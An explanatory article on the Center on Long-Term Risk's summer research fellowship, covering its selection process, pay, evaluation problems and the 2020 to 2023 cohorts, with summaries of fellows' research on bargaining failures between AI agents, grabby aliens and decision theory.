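# The Center on Long-Term Risk's Summer Research Fellowship: structure, research and outcomes by cohort

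## What the Center on Long-Term Risk is and how its summer fellowship works

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a research charity in London that looks for ways to prevent extreme suffering in the long-term future. Its main subject is conflict between advanced AI systems. Every summer since 2020, CLR has run the Summer Research Fellowship, which pays a small group of people, from undergraduates to researchers with doctorates, to work on a project under a mentor.

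CLR grew out of a student group in Switzerland. According to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), the group's members did exploratory work from 2011 to 2016, much of it under the name Foundational Research Institute. The institute was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The staff moved from Berlin to London in late 2019. In March 2020 they dropped the old name, which had come to seem grandiose for such a small group (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). CLR ran its first fellowship that year and became an independent UK charity at the end of 2021.

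CLR's most important backer in those years was the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that began work in 2019. CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* credited this donor with the charity's good finances and warned that CLR might struggle to keep operating at the same level without it. CLR's staff also advised the donor on its grants, one of which was a $15 million commitment to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation by AI systems. The donor became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the *Polaris Ventures* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. It seems to have changed its name again, to Macroscopic Ventures. A sentence CLR published about its grant advice named Polaris Ventures in 2024 and Macroscopic Ventures in 2025. CLR's other institutional donors include Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient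 Giving) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### S-risks and failed bargains

An s-risk is a risk of events that cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale. CLR judges significance relative to the suffering already expected in the future, so even a very large disaster is not an s-risk if it would add little to that total. CLR has in mind scenarios in which a large share of all future sentient beings end up in intense misery with no way out. It thinks transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, is the most likely way such a state could become permanent.

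Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can cooperate and avoid costly conflict with each other and with people. In a hypothetical example of the failures it addresses, two companies each use an AI system to negotiate how to split a resource worth 100. Fighting would destroy 60 and leave each side with 20, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 20. One developer has trained its system to insist on equal shares, and the other has trained its system to insist on shares proportional to investment, which would give it 70. Both systems refuse offers they class as unfair, because a negotiator that always gives way can be exploited. Their demands total 120 and neither yields, so they fight and each side gets 20.

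The two sides in this example fail to agree even though neither system has malfunctioned. Game theorists call this problem equilibrium selection, because many different splits would be stable if both sides expected them, but the two sides expect different ones. Such failures were a major theme of CLR's research in the year of the first fellowship. CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* suggested that AI developers might reduce the risk by coordinating on certain features of their systems. For example, the two companies could agree on a standard of fairness before training begins. CLR has since put much of its effort into "safe Pareto improvements", which are roughly changes to how AI systems bargain that reduce the damage from conflict without changing either side's bargaining position. In this example, the systems might bargain exactly as before but, if they failed to agree, use a procedure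 that destroys less than a fight would.

Such cases relate to s-risks because of the size of the stakes. If the bargainers control armies or whole economies, a breakdown could be catastrophic, and a bad bargaining policy could be impossible to correct once the systems have committed to it. Making each system loyal to its developer would not be enough to prevent a breakdown, since both systems in the example are loyal. CLR has also explored the opposite case, in which developers fail to give a system the right goals but still make it bargain cooperatively. In December 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) still described reducing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems as its primary research.

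It is much less clear how much anyone can do about s-risks now. In its review of 2021, CLR acknowledged that its best ideas for reducing them were either indirect, such as doing more research and training more people, or too fragile to act on yet. This helps explain why a charity with the equivalent of about fourteen full-time staff runs a fellowship.

### From application to the last week

Applicants for the most recent round went through four stages between March and May, for a fellowship starting at the end of June. They began with a form that could take five minutes, according to CLR's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026). Those who got through spent one to three hours answering longer questions, and those who passed that stage took a research test of about eight hours, for which CLR paid £350. The last stage was a video interview, in which candidates for experimental work presented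 their test results.

In earlier rounds, CLR asked applicants for more at the start and relied on a research proposal of up to two pages, along with ideas for other projects. CLR wrote in *Summer Research Fellowship 2023* (2023) that selection depended in large part on whether a mentor wanted to supervise the applicant, given the mentor's own interests. CLR sets no minimum formal qualifications, and it wrote in its 2022 call, *Apply to CLR as a researcher or summer research fellow!*, that many past fellows had arrived with little or no research experience.

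Fellows choose a project with their mentor. In 2026, those on the experimental side could propose their own, take a question from CLR's list or join work that a staff member had already begun. Mentors are usually CLR staff but can be outsiders. Daniel Kokotajlo, for instance, continued to mentor fellows after leaving CLR for OpenAI in 2022. According to CLR's call for the 2024 fellowship, fellows meet weekly with their mentor, who comments on their work, and attend team and fellowship meetings, where they occasionally present their progress.

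CLR prefers fellows to work from its London office, and it can usually sponsor a temporary visa for those from abroad. It makes exceptions on location, dates, hours and pay for candidates it particularly wants. It considered moving the 2024 programme to Berkeley, California. In 2025 it offered desks in both cities, but the Berkeley desks were normally only for people who already had the right to work in the United States.

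Fellows don't have to finish a paper by the end of the programme. CLR's current programme page, *Summer Research Fellowship*, gives career development as the main purpose. Fellows learn about s-risks, find out whether research suits them and improve their skills, while research results are welcome but secondary. Some past fellows started what became their main project more than a month after arriving, which in an eight-week programme leaves less than half the time for it. By contrast, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford expected a research article or something similar from each fellow in its six-week *Summer Research Fellowship*.

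CLR names four kinds of applicant who have often become fellows. The first are at the very start of their careers, still at university or even at school, and have a strong interest in s-risks but don't yet know whether research is for them. The second are seriously considering a career change to s-risk research, perhaps at CLR. The third want a research career elsewhere and hope to understand the broad strategic questions about s-risks first. The fourth are experienced researchers, often with a doctorate finished or under way, whose existing work overlaps with CLR's, and who don't have to consider s-risks a priority.

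A school-leaver and a late-stage doctoral student will gain different things from the same summer, and a count of papers would mostly reflect what the doctoral student gained. The balance between the groups has also shifted. In 2025 and 2026 CLR gave preference to possible recruits and to experiments on language models, and it warned applicants with other motives that it would probably hold them to a higher standard.

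### Length, pay and cost

The fellowship has become shorter since it began, and the advertised pay has risen by almost a quarter since 2022. The lengths for 2020 and 2021 come from CLR's annual reviews. All later figures are advertised terms, including those in CLR's *Summer Research Fellowship 2025* (2025), so individual fellows may have had different arrangements.

| Year | Length | Pay per month | Pay for the selection task |
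|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Three months | Not in CLR's review | Not in CLR's review |
| 2021 | Three months | Not in CLR's review | Not in CLR's review |
| 2022 | Nine weeks | £4,000 in London | £400 |
| 2023 | Eight weeks | £1,800 to £4,000, depending on funds | £250 |
| 2024 | Eight weeks | £4,000 in London | £350 |
| 2025 | Eight weeks | £4,925 | £350 |
| 2026 | Eight weeks | £4,925 | £350 |

The wide range for 2023 reflects a funding shortfall that began in late 2022.

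At £4,925 a month, CLR pays a fellow about £9,100 for exactly eight weeks, or £9,850 for two full calendar months. CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* for 2023 put the charity's total spending at £2.0 million. Two months' pay for that year's ten fellows would have cost about £80,000, or 4 per cent of the total, even at the top of the advertised range.

Besides paying fellows, CLR covers travel and visa costs for those who relocate, and in 2023 it gave each fellow up to £625 for health and £375 for professional development. Fellows also use office space, and the charity spent £441,025 on rent and maintenance that year. CLR pays applicants for the research tests used in selection, and twenty-six of these tests cost as much as one fellow's pay for eight weeks.

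Fellows also take up mentors' time, which CLR doesn't put a price on. Each fellow meets at least weekly with a researcher who would otherwise be doing research, and the least experienced fellows presumably need the most help. CLR said it expected to make only two to four offers in 2025 because it was short of mentors. In that year at least, £9,100 was a poor guide to the resources needed for one more fellow.

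### What would count as success

Four outcomes offer some evidence of whether the money and time are well spent, though each can be misleading: the research that fellows produce, the number of fellows CLR hires, the careers of those it doesn't hire, and what fellows think of the experience.

Published research is the easiest output to inspect, but it doesn't include all of the work. CLR keeps much of its own research private because it thinks that drawing attention to s-risks could do harm. The projects on CLR's list of fellows' publications all began during a fellowship, but some were published afterwards.

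CLR reports that most of the researchers it hired over the last four years had been fellows first. However, it uses the fellowship partly to choose staff. In its call for applications for 2022, CLR told people applying for permanent research posts that it might invite some of them, especially those with little experience, to do the fellowship instead of an ordinary work trial. One would therefore expect a high share of new staff to be former fellows, even if they learned nothing from it.

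Grants need similar care as evidence of the programme's success. CLR runs the CLR Fund for people who want to do research on its priorities, and three fund managers decide by simple majority whom to support. CLR's *CLR Fund* page lists 46 grants since 2018, from $1,300 for research on misbehaviour in language models to $251,060 for a project on bargaining at the University of Michigan. Several went to former fellows, including £39,180 to Sylvester Kollin for a master's degree in philosophy of science. Others paid people for joint work with CLR staff before their fellowship started. CLR treated hires and grants as a good sign for the programme after its first year. They show that CLR thought well of the people concerned, but they are not an independent assessment, because CLR also ran the programme and chose the fellows.

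Fellows have given their opinions of the programme mainly in surveys and in testimonials that CLR selected. The current programme page has seven testimonials, five of them by fellows who went on to a job at CLR or a grant from the CLR Fund. Their praise may be sincere, but it is little evidence of how the summer went for someone who left and did something else.

Fellows' later careers outside CLR are in some ways the most interesting outcome. The main difficulty in assessing them is working out the counterfactual effect, which is the difference the fellowship made compared with what the fellow would have done without it. For example, suppose two fellows both join an AI safety organisation in the autumn. One already had the offer in the spring and would have taken it anyway. The other had planned to return to a software job but changed course because of a conversation with a mentor. The fellowship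 changed only the second fellow's career, but a list of alumni would not show this. The effect can also be negative, if a fellow turned down something better to attend.

In 2020 and 2021, CLR asked fellows to rate the summer against what they would otherwise have been doing, on a scale from less than a tenth as valuable to more than thirty times as valuable. These ratings are useful, but fellows had to guess how the alternative would have gone. Tracking applicants who reached the final interview and narrowly missed a place would give a better comparison. In 2022, CLR told donors that its fellowship had been a springboard to organisations such as Redwood Research and Rethink Priorities, but added in a footnote that it had not systematically assessed how much difference the fellowship had made to those careers.

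## The 2020 and 2021 cohorts

CLR received 67 applications for its first fellowship and offered places to 11 people. All accepted, but two deferred until 2021, leaving nine fellows in the summer of 2020. In its review of 2020, CLR wrote that it had made "at least four hires and two grants as a direct result". Four hires from a group of nine was a lot for a charity with about ten full-time staff.

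CLR did not say who the four were. It hired six people for its research team that year: Alex Lyzhov, Emery Cooper, Daniel Kokotajlo, Julian Stastny, Maxime Riché and Jia Yuan Loke. CLR's programme page lists projects by Stastny and Loke among the work that fellows began during their fellowship. Both had jobs at CLR by the end of 2020, so they must have been fellows that summer. The other two or more could be any of the remaining four hires. The grants are no clearer, because CLR made three to junior researchers in 2020 and one recipient, Rory Svarc, was a fellow in 2021.

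CLR also wrote that it was still working on a more rigorous evaluation of what the fellows experienced and how they benefited. It did not report the results in its reviews of 2021 or 2022.

The Future of Humanity Institute's public review of its own 2020 fellowship shows what such an evaluation could contain. The institute took 27 fellows from about 300 applicants for a six-week remote programme, and it published their lowest ratings as well as the averages. Fellows rated the summer 8.6 out of 10 on average compared with what they would otherwise have done, with a minimum of 5. They gave an average of 8.9 for how strongly they would recommend it to a friend, though one fellow answered 2.

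Fifteen of the 27 reported some difficulty with their mental health during the programme, which took place in the first year of the pandemic. Four of these thought the fellowship had contributed, for instance because it was unclear what would count as success. Two fellows had sometimes felt unwelcome. The organisers estimated that they had spent about 280 hours on the programme and the mentors about 170. They listed their own mistakes and concluded that the fellowship had clearly done more good than harm but was not clearly an outstanding success. They also warned that their account was probably too favourable because they had not deliberately sought negative feedback.

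One of the institute's fellows found paid research work with their mentor, and another received two grants. CLR's fellowship led to more jobs with a third as many people, but CLR was hiring at the time and its programme lasted twice as long. The Oxford organisers also counted two fellows who had become less inclined towards a research career, which can be valuable to learn but would not appear in a list of hires and grants.

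### Fourteen fellows and an average of 9.9

In 2021 CLR ran the fellowship from the end of June to the end of October, with two groups of seven. The first group was Tristan Cook, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Euan McLean, Francis Priestland, Tom Shlomi, Rory Svarc and Gustavs Zilgalvis. The second was Lewis Hammond, Sara Haxhia, Julia Karbing, Megan Kinniment, Jack Koch, Nicolas Macé and Francis Rhys Ward. A fifteenth fellow, Hadrien Pouget, spent three months at CLR in the spring. CLR's review of 2021 has no figure for applications.

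Every fellow who answered CLR's survey gave 5 out of 5 when asked whether they were glad to have taken part. They gave an average of 9.9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend the programme to a friend with a similar background.

CLR did not publish the number of respondents, but if fellows answered in whole numbers, an average of 9.9 requires at least seven, or half of the two summer groups. With six respondents, the highest average below a perfect 10 would be 9.83 (one 9 and five 10s), which rounds to 9.8. Those who answered were clearly very satisfied, but up to seven fellows may not have answered, and unhappy people may be less inclined to fill in a survey. If seven fellows responded and the other seven would each have given a 5, the average for all fourteen would have been 7.4.

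Even a complete set of answers would have left much uncertain. When almost everyone gives top marks, the organisers can't tell which parts of the programme worked best or whether the next one is an improvement. High marks also seem to have been normal at CLR's events. Two introductory seminars on s-risks that year scored 4.7 and 4.8 out of 5 on a similar question about recommending them. A fellow could also be glad to have taken part because the summer was pleasant and well paid, even if it made no difference to their career.

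Some respondents may have had reasons to answer favourably, since three fellows joined CLR's staff and others received money from the CLR Fund. In a group this small, a critic might also be easy to recognise, even in an anonymous survey.

### What fellows said in public

CLR chose the testimonials on its programme page, and none is critical. Five of the seven are from 2021, all by members of the second group, and none is from 2020. The most informative are by doctoral students. Hammond valued the chance to pursue research that a doctorate would have left no time for, and Ward liked being free to pursue existing interests as part of a PhD. Kinniment wrote that the summer had helped her work out what kinds of research she liked.

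CLR's 2022 review, which was also an appeal for donations, included a testimonial from Michael Aird, a 2020 fellow. Aird had by then become a senior research manager at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement. Aird reported learning a lot about how to do research, and drawing on the way CLR ran its programme when helping to design another fellowship. Most fellows described less specific benefits. Aird also commented on CLR's 2020 review, according to the acknowledgements in its EA Forum version.

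Two former fellows, apparently also from 2020, commented on the programme under *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), an EA Forum post whose questions included how good CLR was at training researchers. One said they had learned a lot and thought other fellows felt the same, but had not considered how much they had gained compared with the alternative. The other called the fellowship probably their best career decision so far, and attributed 60 to 70 per cent of the benefit to joining a network of people they respected and the rest to the fellowship itself.

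The Future of Humanity Institute's figures also suggest that contacts matter. Before its programme, the median fellow knew five people more experienced in long-term questions whom they would feel comfortable asking for advice, and the fellowship added another six. If much of the value comes from contacts, a list of publications won't measure it.

A reader of the comments about CLR pointed out that people with bad experiences might keep quiet to avoid giving offence. The first former fellow agreed, and added that several people from the same summer still worked at CLR and might hold back to avoid looking defensive. This person had also lost touch with some fellows, who might have had a worse time. Public criticism by fellows from either year is hard to find, but for these reasons this is only weak evidence that they had no complaints.

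### Agents with different standards of fairness

One project that began in the fellowship became part of CLR's main work on failed bargains. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when AI agents trained separately by two developers interact. Stastny did part of the research as an intern at CLR. His five coauthors included three current or former CLR staff and Allan Dafoe of DeepMind.

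Their simplest example is a game in which two players each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. Both get nothing if they choose differently. The first player gains more from Bach and the second more from Stravinsky. The payoffs are as follows, with three ways of judging them.

| Outcome | First player | Second player | Sum | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
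| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both follow the same coin toss (average) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| They choose differently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A utilitarian wants the largest sum of the players' payoffs and picks Bach. An egalitarian wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible and picks Stravinsky. Someone who follows the mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution wants the largest product of payoffs and tosses a coin. All three standards are impartial, because swapping the players would not change the result. Two agents can therefore each follow an impartial standard and still end up with nothing, because one goes to Bach and the other to Stravinsky.

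Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It depends on the game being asymmetric. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other, a coin toss that both players could see would be the best choice by every impartial standard.

They tested the idea with two learning methods. In one, each agent accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other learns. The other is a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent learns to cooperate according to a given standard and to punish a partner that stops cooperating. They then paired agents from separate training runs. The pairs usually cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game of collecting coins on a grid, which each have one obvious way to cooperate. In two games with several reasonable ways to cooperate, the pairs did slightly worse when both agents had the same standard and much worse when their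 standards differed.

One of these harder games also involves collecting coins. The agents can pick up some coins only by stepping on them together, which produces the largest total but favours one player. Other coins are for one player alone. A utilitarian agent's standard is that both players should always go for the shared coins, while an inequality-averse agent's standard is that the disadvantaged player should sometimes take a coin of its own without being punished. The table gives the scores for tit-for-tat agents. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two standards.

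| One agent's standard | Other agent is utilitarian | Other agent dislikes inequality | Other agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Dislikes inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Opposed standards did almost no harm when the shared coins favoured the agent that dislikes inequality (0.92), but led to near-total failure when they favoured its utilitarian partner (0.12). A likely explanation is that, in the second case, the disadvantaged agent takes extra coins to reduce inequality, and its partner mistakes this for cheating and punishes it. When the agent that dislikes inequality is the favoured one, it is willing to give up coins that its partner doesn't try to take. On this reading, different ideas of fairness cause conflict mainly when each side claims more than the other's standard allows.

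The proposed remedy is to give an agent a set of acceptable standards instead of one. When its partner seems to be following a different standard from that set, the agent picks again from the set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of its standards. In the pairing that scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.91 when the utilitarian agent would accept either standard, and to 0.69 when only its partner would.

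But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. In the concert game, a developer who knows that the second player will adapt can get 4 instead of 2 by sending a first player that insists on Bach. If both developers reason like this, both agents are stubborn and neither gets anything. Stastny and colleagues argue that some trade-off between being flexible and being hard to exploit is unavoidable, even if the agents can send each other messages.

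The experiments were small and made the agents' task easier in some ways. Each agent knew its partner's payoffs, which real negotiators usually try to hide, and the researchers wrote the list of acceptable standards by hand. They also discarded some training runs, including concert-game runs in which an agent meant to be utilitarian had learned the egalitarian outcome. The results show how this kind of failure can happen, but give little idea of how often it would happen between real systems.

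Two workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper in 2021. Research on the subject soon moved to language models. In 2022, CLR began building tests of how these models behave in situations that call for cooperation. In 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation ran a contest for language-model agents in text-based worlds. According to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*, the contest had 197 participants and 878 submissions, 15 of which beat the organisers' best agent. Language models can discuss which principle to apply, as Stastny and colleagues had hoped future agents might, but a developer could still gain by making its model stubborn.

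### How many alien civilisations to expect

Tristan Cook began a project about aliens as a fellow in 2021, supervised by Daniel Kokotajlo. It built on a model by Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson, who thought that humans had arrived puzzlingly early in the history of the universe. If intelligent life depends on several very unlikely steps, most of it should appear much later, on planets that stay habitable far longer than the Earth. Their explanation, summarised in *An Adventure*, was that "grabby" civilisations spread quickly through space and prevent new ones from arising in the regions they control, so any civilisation that arises on its own must do so early. Hanson and his colleagues estimated that grabby civilisations probably already control more than a third of the universe.

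Cook rebuilt the model with eight uncertain inputs. Four described how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve, including the number of unlikely steps and how long each takes on average. Two covered how long planets stay habitable and how hospitable the early universe was. The last two were the share of civilisations that become grabby and how fast they expand. He chose three sets of starting probabilities, from pessimistic to optimistic about how easily life arises. He then updated them on the observations that humans appeared about 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet that has been habitable for roughly 4.5 billion years and has about one billion left, and that they see no grabby civilisations.

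The answer depends heavily on how one reasons from one's own existence. Suppose two universes are equally likely. The first has 1,000 civilisations, ten of them like ours, and the second has ten, one of them like ours. The self-indication assumption favours the first universe by ten to one, because it contains ten times as many civilisations like ours. The self-sampling assumption favours the second by ten to one, because a civilisation picked at random there is ten times as likely to be like ours.

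Cook found the same split in his model. Under the self-indication assumption, the probability that humanity is alone in the observable universe was below 0.1 per cent for all three sets of starting probabilities. Under a version of the self-sampling assumption that counts only civilisations that haven't yet become grabby, the probability was 64, 85 or 92 per cent, depending on the set. Hanson and his co-authors had implicitly used that version and concluded that grabby civilisations were common. Cook could not reproduce their result and thought they might have made an error. His own result depended on whether planets around red dwarfs, small and very long-lived stars, can support advanced life. If they certainly can, the self-sampling assumption also points to grabby civilisations in humanity's future.

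Cook preferred to ask how one should act rather than settle on a probability. He argued that someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should act as if the universe contains other grabby civilisations, because there would then be more copies of that person making the same choice. Someone who cares about average wellbeing should usually act as if there are no others, because humanity's descendants would then make up a larger share of everyone who ever lives.

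CLR was interested in whether AI systems descended from ours might one day meet and fight those of another civilisation. Cook suggested that people could reduce this risk now if the values and commitments of advanced AI become permanent early on. This argument depends on a long chain of assumptions, and even in his scenarios with more civilisations, contact would probably be hundreds of millions of years away.

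According to the EA Forum's *Grabby aliens* entry, the report appeared on 23 April 2022, about six months after the fellowship ended. CLR wrote that S. Jay Olson, who had published on the same question, called it "fascinating and complete", and that Hanson encouraged Cook to publish it academically. Hanson's encouragement is especially good evidence of quality because the report disputed one of his main results.

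CLR also lists two posts by Jack Koch, *Grokking the Intentional Stance* and *Integrating Three Models of (Human) Cognition*, and one by Loke, *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*. Koch was the only member of the 2021 groups with a publication in CLR's review of that year. The review lists Loke's post and the paper on normative disagreement under staff publications, although both began in the fellowship. A count of fellows' work at the end of each summer would have missed both, along with Cook's report.

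### Where the fellows went

CLR did not name the three 2021 fellows who took permanent posts there. One was Macé, who became a research analyst in the group that studies the causes of conflict. Cook, who was on CLR's research staff in 2022, was presumably another. Three of fourteen is a lower share than in 2020, when at least four of nine fellows took permanent posts, but several of the 2021 fellows were partway through doctorates. Ward, for instance, went back to a PhD at Imperial College London.

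Hammond also continued a doctorate (at Oxford, according to CLR's review of 2021) while working part-time for the Cooperative AI Foundation. By 2024 Hammond was its research director and led the staff jointly with the managing director. This is the most prominent position outside CLR that any fellow from these two years is known to have reached through the programme's contacts. However, CLR staff had advised the foundation's original donor, and three of them had formed the team that set it up, which Hammond then joined. The fellowship may well have led to the job, but because of these ties the appointment is weaker evidence of how outsiders viewed CLR's training than a post at an unconnected organisation would be.

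After the summer, Kinniment received a grant from the CLR Fund for self-study, and Karbing combined a similar grant with community building. Kinniment had also been one of 27 fellows at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2020, where she drafted a review of moral psychology research. She came to CLR with research experience and contacts from that similar programme, so it is hard to say how much either summer contributed to what she did next.

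## The 2022, 2023 and 2024 cohorts

CLR received 81 applications for the 2022 fellowship and made ten offers. Nine people took part: Alan Chan, James Faville, Sylvester Kollin, Nathaniel Sauerberg, Nisan Stiennon, Mia Taylor, David Udell, Hjalmar Wijk and Quratul Zainab. CLR's review of 2022 reports outcomes for four of them. Kollin published two posts on decision theory, and Udell moved on to shard theory, which is about how AI systems come to value things. Wijk went to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, and Taylor took a job at CLR.

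Fellows gave an average score of 4.8 out of 5 for being glad they took part and 9.5 out of 10 for being willing to recommend the programme to a friend, both slightly lower than in 2021. At least one fellow probably didn't answer the second question, because nine whole-number answers can't average 9.5 (a total of 85 gives 9.4, and 86 gives 9.6). CLR asked the same question about its introductory course on s-risks, which had fourteen participants that year, and the average was 8.6, so people who came to CLR's programmes didn't automatically give nines.

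### Cooperation between imperfect twins

One of Kollin's posts, *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, is about a standard puzzle in decision theory. Two very similar agents must each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, that agent gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other agent does. Two agents who follow causal decision theory consider only what their own choices cause, so both defect and get $1,000 each.

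Functional decision theory (FDT) is supposed to avoid this. Under FDT, an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of the algorithm it runs. An exact copy runs the same algorithm and must give the same output, so the agent is in effect choosing for both and should cooperate.

Kollin objects that real agents are not exact copies. Working out what the ideal theory recommends in a complicated situation takes too much computation, so each agent must use shortcuts. Two agents with different shortcuts run different algorithms, even if their results are similar. On FDT's usual formulation, neither agent's choice then affects the other's, so both defect.

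Kollin prefers a version of the theory in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the other agent will make the same choice, cooperating is worth $900,000 on average and defecting $101,000. With these payoffs, cooperating is worth more whenever the chance of a match is above 50.05 per cent, so the agents need only be roughly alike.

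A defender of FDT could reply that the two agents might happen to use exactly the same shortcuts, in which case each would control the other's choice. Kollin thinks this is far too unlikely to matter, since there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory. But with the payoffs above, a chance of just over one in 1,000 would be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Kollin's objection is therefore weaker when there is much more to gain from cooperating than from defecting. One commenter made the more basic complaint that the diagrams showing which algorithm affects which are practical models that agents can draw in different ways, and that Kollin was taking their rules too seriously.

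Kollin concluded that the evidential version is better for anyone who wants similar agents to cooperate reliably, but that there is no neutral measure of which decision theory performs best. Kollin also accepted that if two developers start their AI systems from different principles, the systems might be too weakly correlated to cooperate under either version.

The question mattered to CLR because some of its staff were studying "evidential cooperation in large worlds". This is the idea that when someone acts well by the values of agents elsewhere in the universe, it is evidence that those agents do the same, even though neither can affect the other. If such cooperation required exact copies, there would be far fewer partners. Kollin kept working with CLR after the summer and wrote a 2023 post on a related subject with Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton, according to CLR's trustees.

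### A springboard to other organisations?

In the same review, CLR called the fellowship a "springboard" and named ARC, Redwood Research, Rethink Priorities and Longview Philanthropy as organisations that junior researchers had moved to. It acknowledged in a footnote that it had not systematically assessed the fellowship's effect on their careers.

Two of the four organizations can be matched to fellows whom CLR named in that review. Wijk went to ARC, and Michael Aird, a 2020 fellow, went to Rethink Priorities. CLR did not say who had gone to Redwood Research or Longview Philanthropy. Aird's testimonial is some evidence that the summer at CLR had an influence.

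Wijk's case is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy chose Wijk for the 2022 cohort of its Century Fellowship, which supports people early in their careers for two years. According to its profile, Wijk also held a fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute and left a doctorate in computer science at Oxford to work at METR, an organisation that began as ARC's evaluations team. Wijk now leads METR's work to identify which AI capabilities pose the greatest risks. With that background, Wijk might well have found a similar job without a summer at CLR.

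Julia Karbing, a 2021 CLR fellow, was also in that eight-person Century Fellowship cohort. The fellows' selection is a good sign from outside the charity that CLR picks able people, although Open Philanthropy has also donated to CLR. It is weaker evidence of what the fellows learned at CLR.

Udell's move to shard theory also involved SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, where John Wentworth was Udell's mentor. Udell (2022) credited the work to the programme in *Shard Theory*, an overview dated 11 August 2022. The theory holds that a reward strengthens whatever computations were active shortly before it. For example, a baby who happens to taste a red lollipop becomes more likely to reach for red discs. Over time a learner picks up many such drives, each triggered by particular situations, and they may compete or bargain with each other. Udell argued that developers could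 therefore partly succeed in giving an AI system human values, even if it also acquired strange ones. The overview came out during the same summer as CLR's fellowship, so there is little basis for crediting CLR with the change of direction. CLR wrote only that Udell had "moved on" to this work.

Of the other five, Sauerberg and Chan were still working with CLR staff in 2023. Sauerberg was an outside collaborator on surrogate goals, harmless extra goals that an AI system could adopt so that anyone threatening it would target those instead of its original goals. Chan helped write a paper on cooperation between language models. Faville commented on a draft of Kollin's post. CLR's reviews do not mention what Stiennon or Zainab did next.

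### From fellow to research director

Taylor had the most prominent career at CLR of the 2022 fellows. She joined the group that studies the causes of conflict, and by 2024 she was mentoring fellows. She also wrote a research agenda on measuring the traits of language models and led CLR's experimental team.

In January 2025 Clifton stepped down as executive director. He explained in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025) that he had become convinced nobody can tell whether efforts to reduce s-risks will lead to less suffering or more. The three researchers on CLR's conceptual team, including Macé, had reached a similar view, but the other staff and the board had not. Taylor became interim research director and Tristan Cook, a 2021 fellow, became managing director, which put two former fellows in charge of the charity. Taylor and Cook wrote that they owed much of their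 development as thinkers to colleagues and mentors at CLR, especially Clifton.

Taylor had said from the start that she would spend four months exploring other options before deciding whether to stay. She left for Forethought, another research organisation, at the end of August 2025, after seeing that summer's fellowship through. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) explained that she expected to do more good by working on other long-term priorities, mainly because she does not share CLR's suffering-focused ethical outlook, which gives special weight to preventing suffering.

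Taylor worked at CLR for three years, so the fellowship clearly succeeded as a way to recruit her. But she left because she disagreed with CLR about what matters most, and a summer of research tests ability better than it tests agreement on priorities. CLR had long accepted fellows who don't put s-risks first, and such people may be more likely to leave.

### Why much of the research stays private

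In its 2022 review, CLR acknowledged that it is difficult to publish an informative review of its research because it worries about drawing attention to s-risks. It did not specify the harm it fears. One possibility is that a detailed study of which threats would be most effective against an AI system could help someone make such threats. CLR also asks applicants to be cautious with information that could be dangerous.

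Caution is only one reason. CLR wrote that most of its research that year had not reached its intended readers, and that much of that work was still in progress. Two of its researchers had many ideas they hadn't yet written up. A year later Clifton described a backlog of internal work that CLR needed to turn into something it could share.

A short list of papers is therefore weak evidence that fellows achieved little. A fellow without a paper may have written a valuable internal memo or may have run out of time after eight or nine weeks, and an outsider can't tell which. CLR's programme page also leaves out some published work. It lists no project by any of the nine 2022 fellows, so it omits both of Kollin's posts, which Kollin published in the context of the fellowship, according to the 2022 review.

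### Less money and more applicants in 2023

CLR was short of money when it planned the next fellowship. In December 2022 it reported a shortfall caused by "recent events", presumably the collapse a month earlier of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruist causes. CLR cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 per cent. Staff took voluntary pay cuts, and these and other savings left the charity with enough money for six months. CLR advertised three to ten fellowship places, depending on funds, and could not promise a definite salary.

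Applications nevertheless more than doubled, to 174. CLR made offers to 13 applicants (7 per cent, down from 12 per cent the year before), and ten people took part. CLR told applicants it was surprised by how many good applications it had received. A reader later asked Clifton whether a lack of talent was really what held the field back, and he replied that talent and funding were both important constraints.

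CLR's finances turned out better than it had feared. Its accounts for 2023 show a surplus of about £1.0 million, with £2.1 million in the bank at the end of December. But CLR had already had to decide in the spring how many people it could afford.

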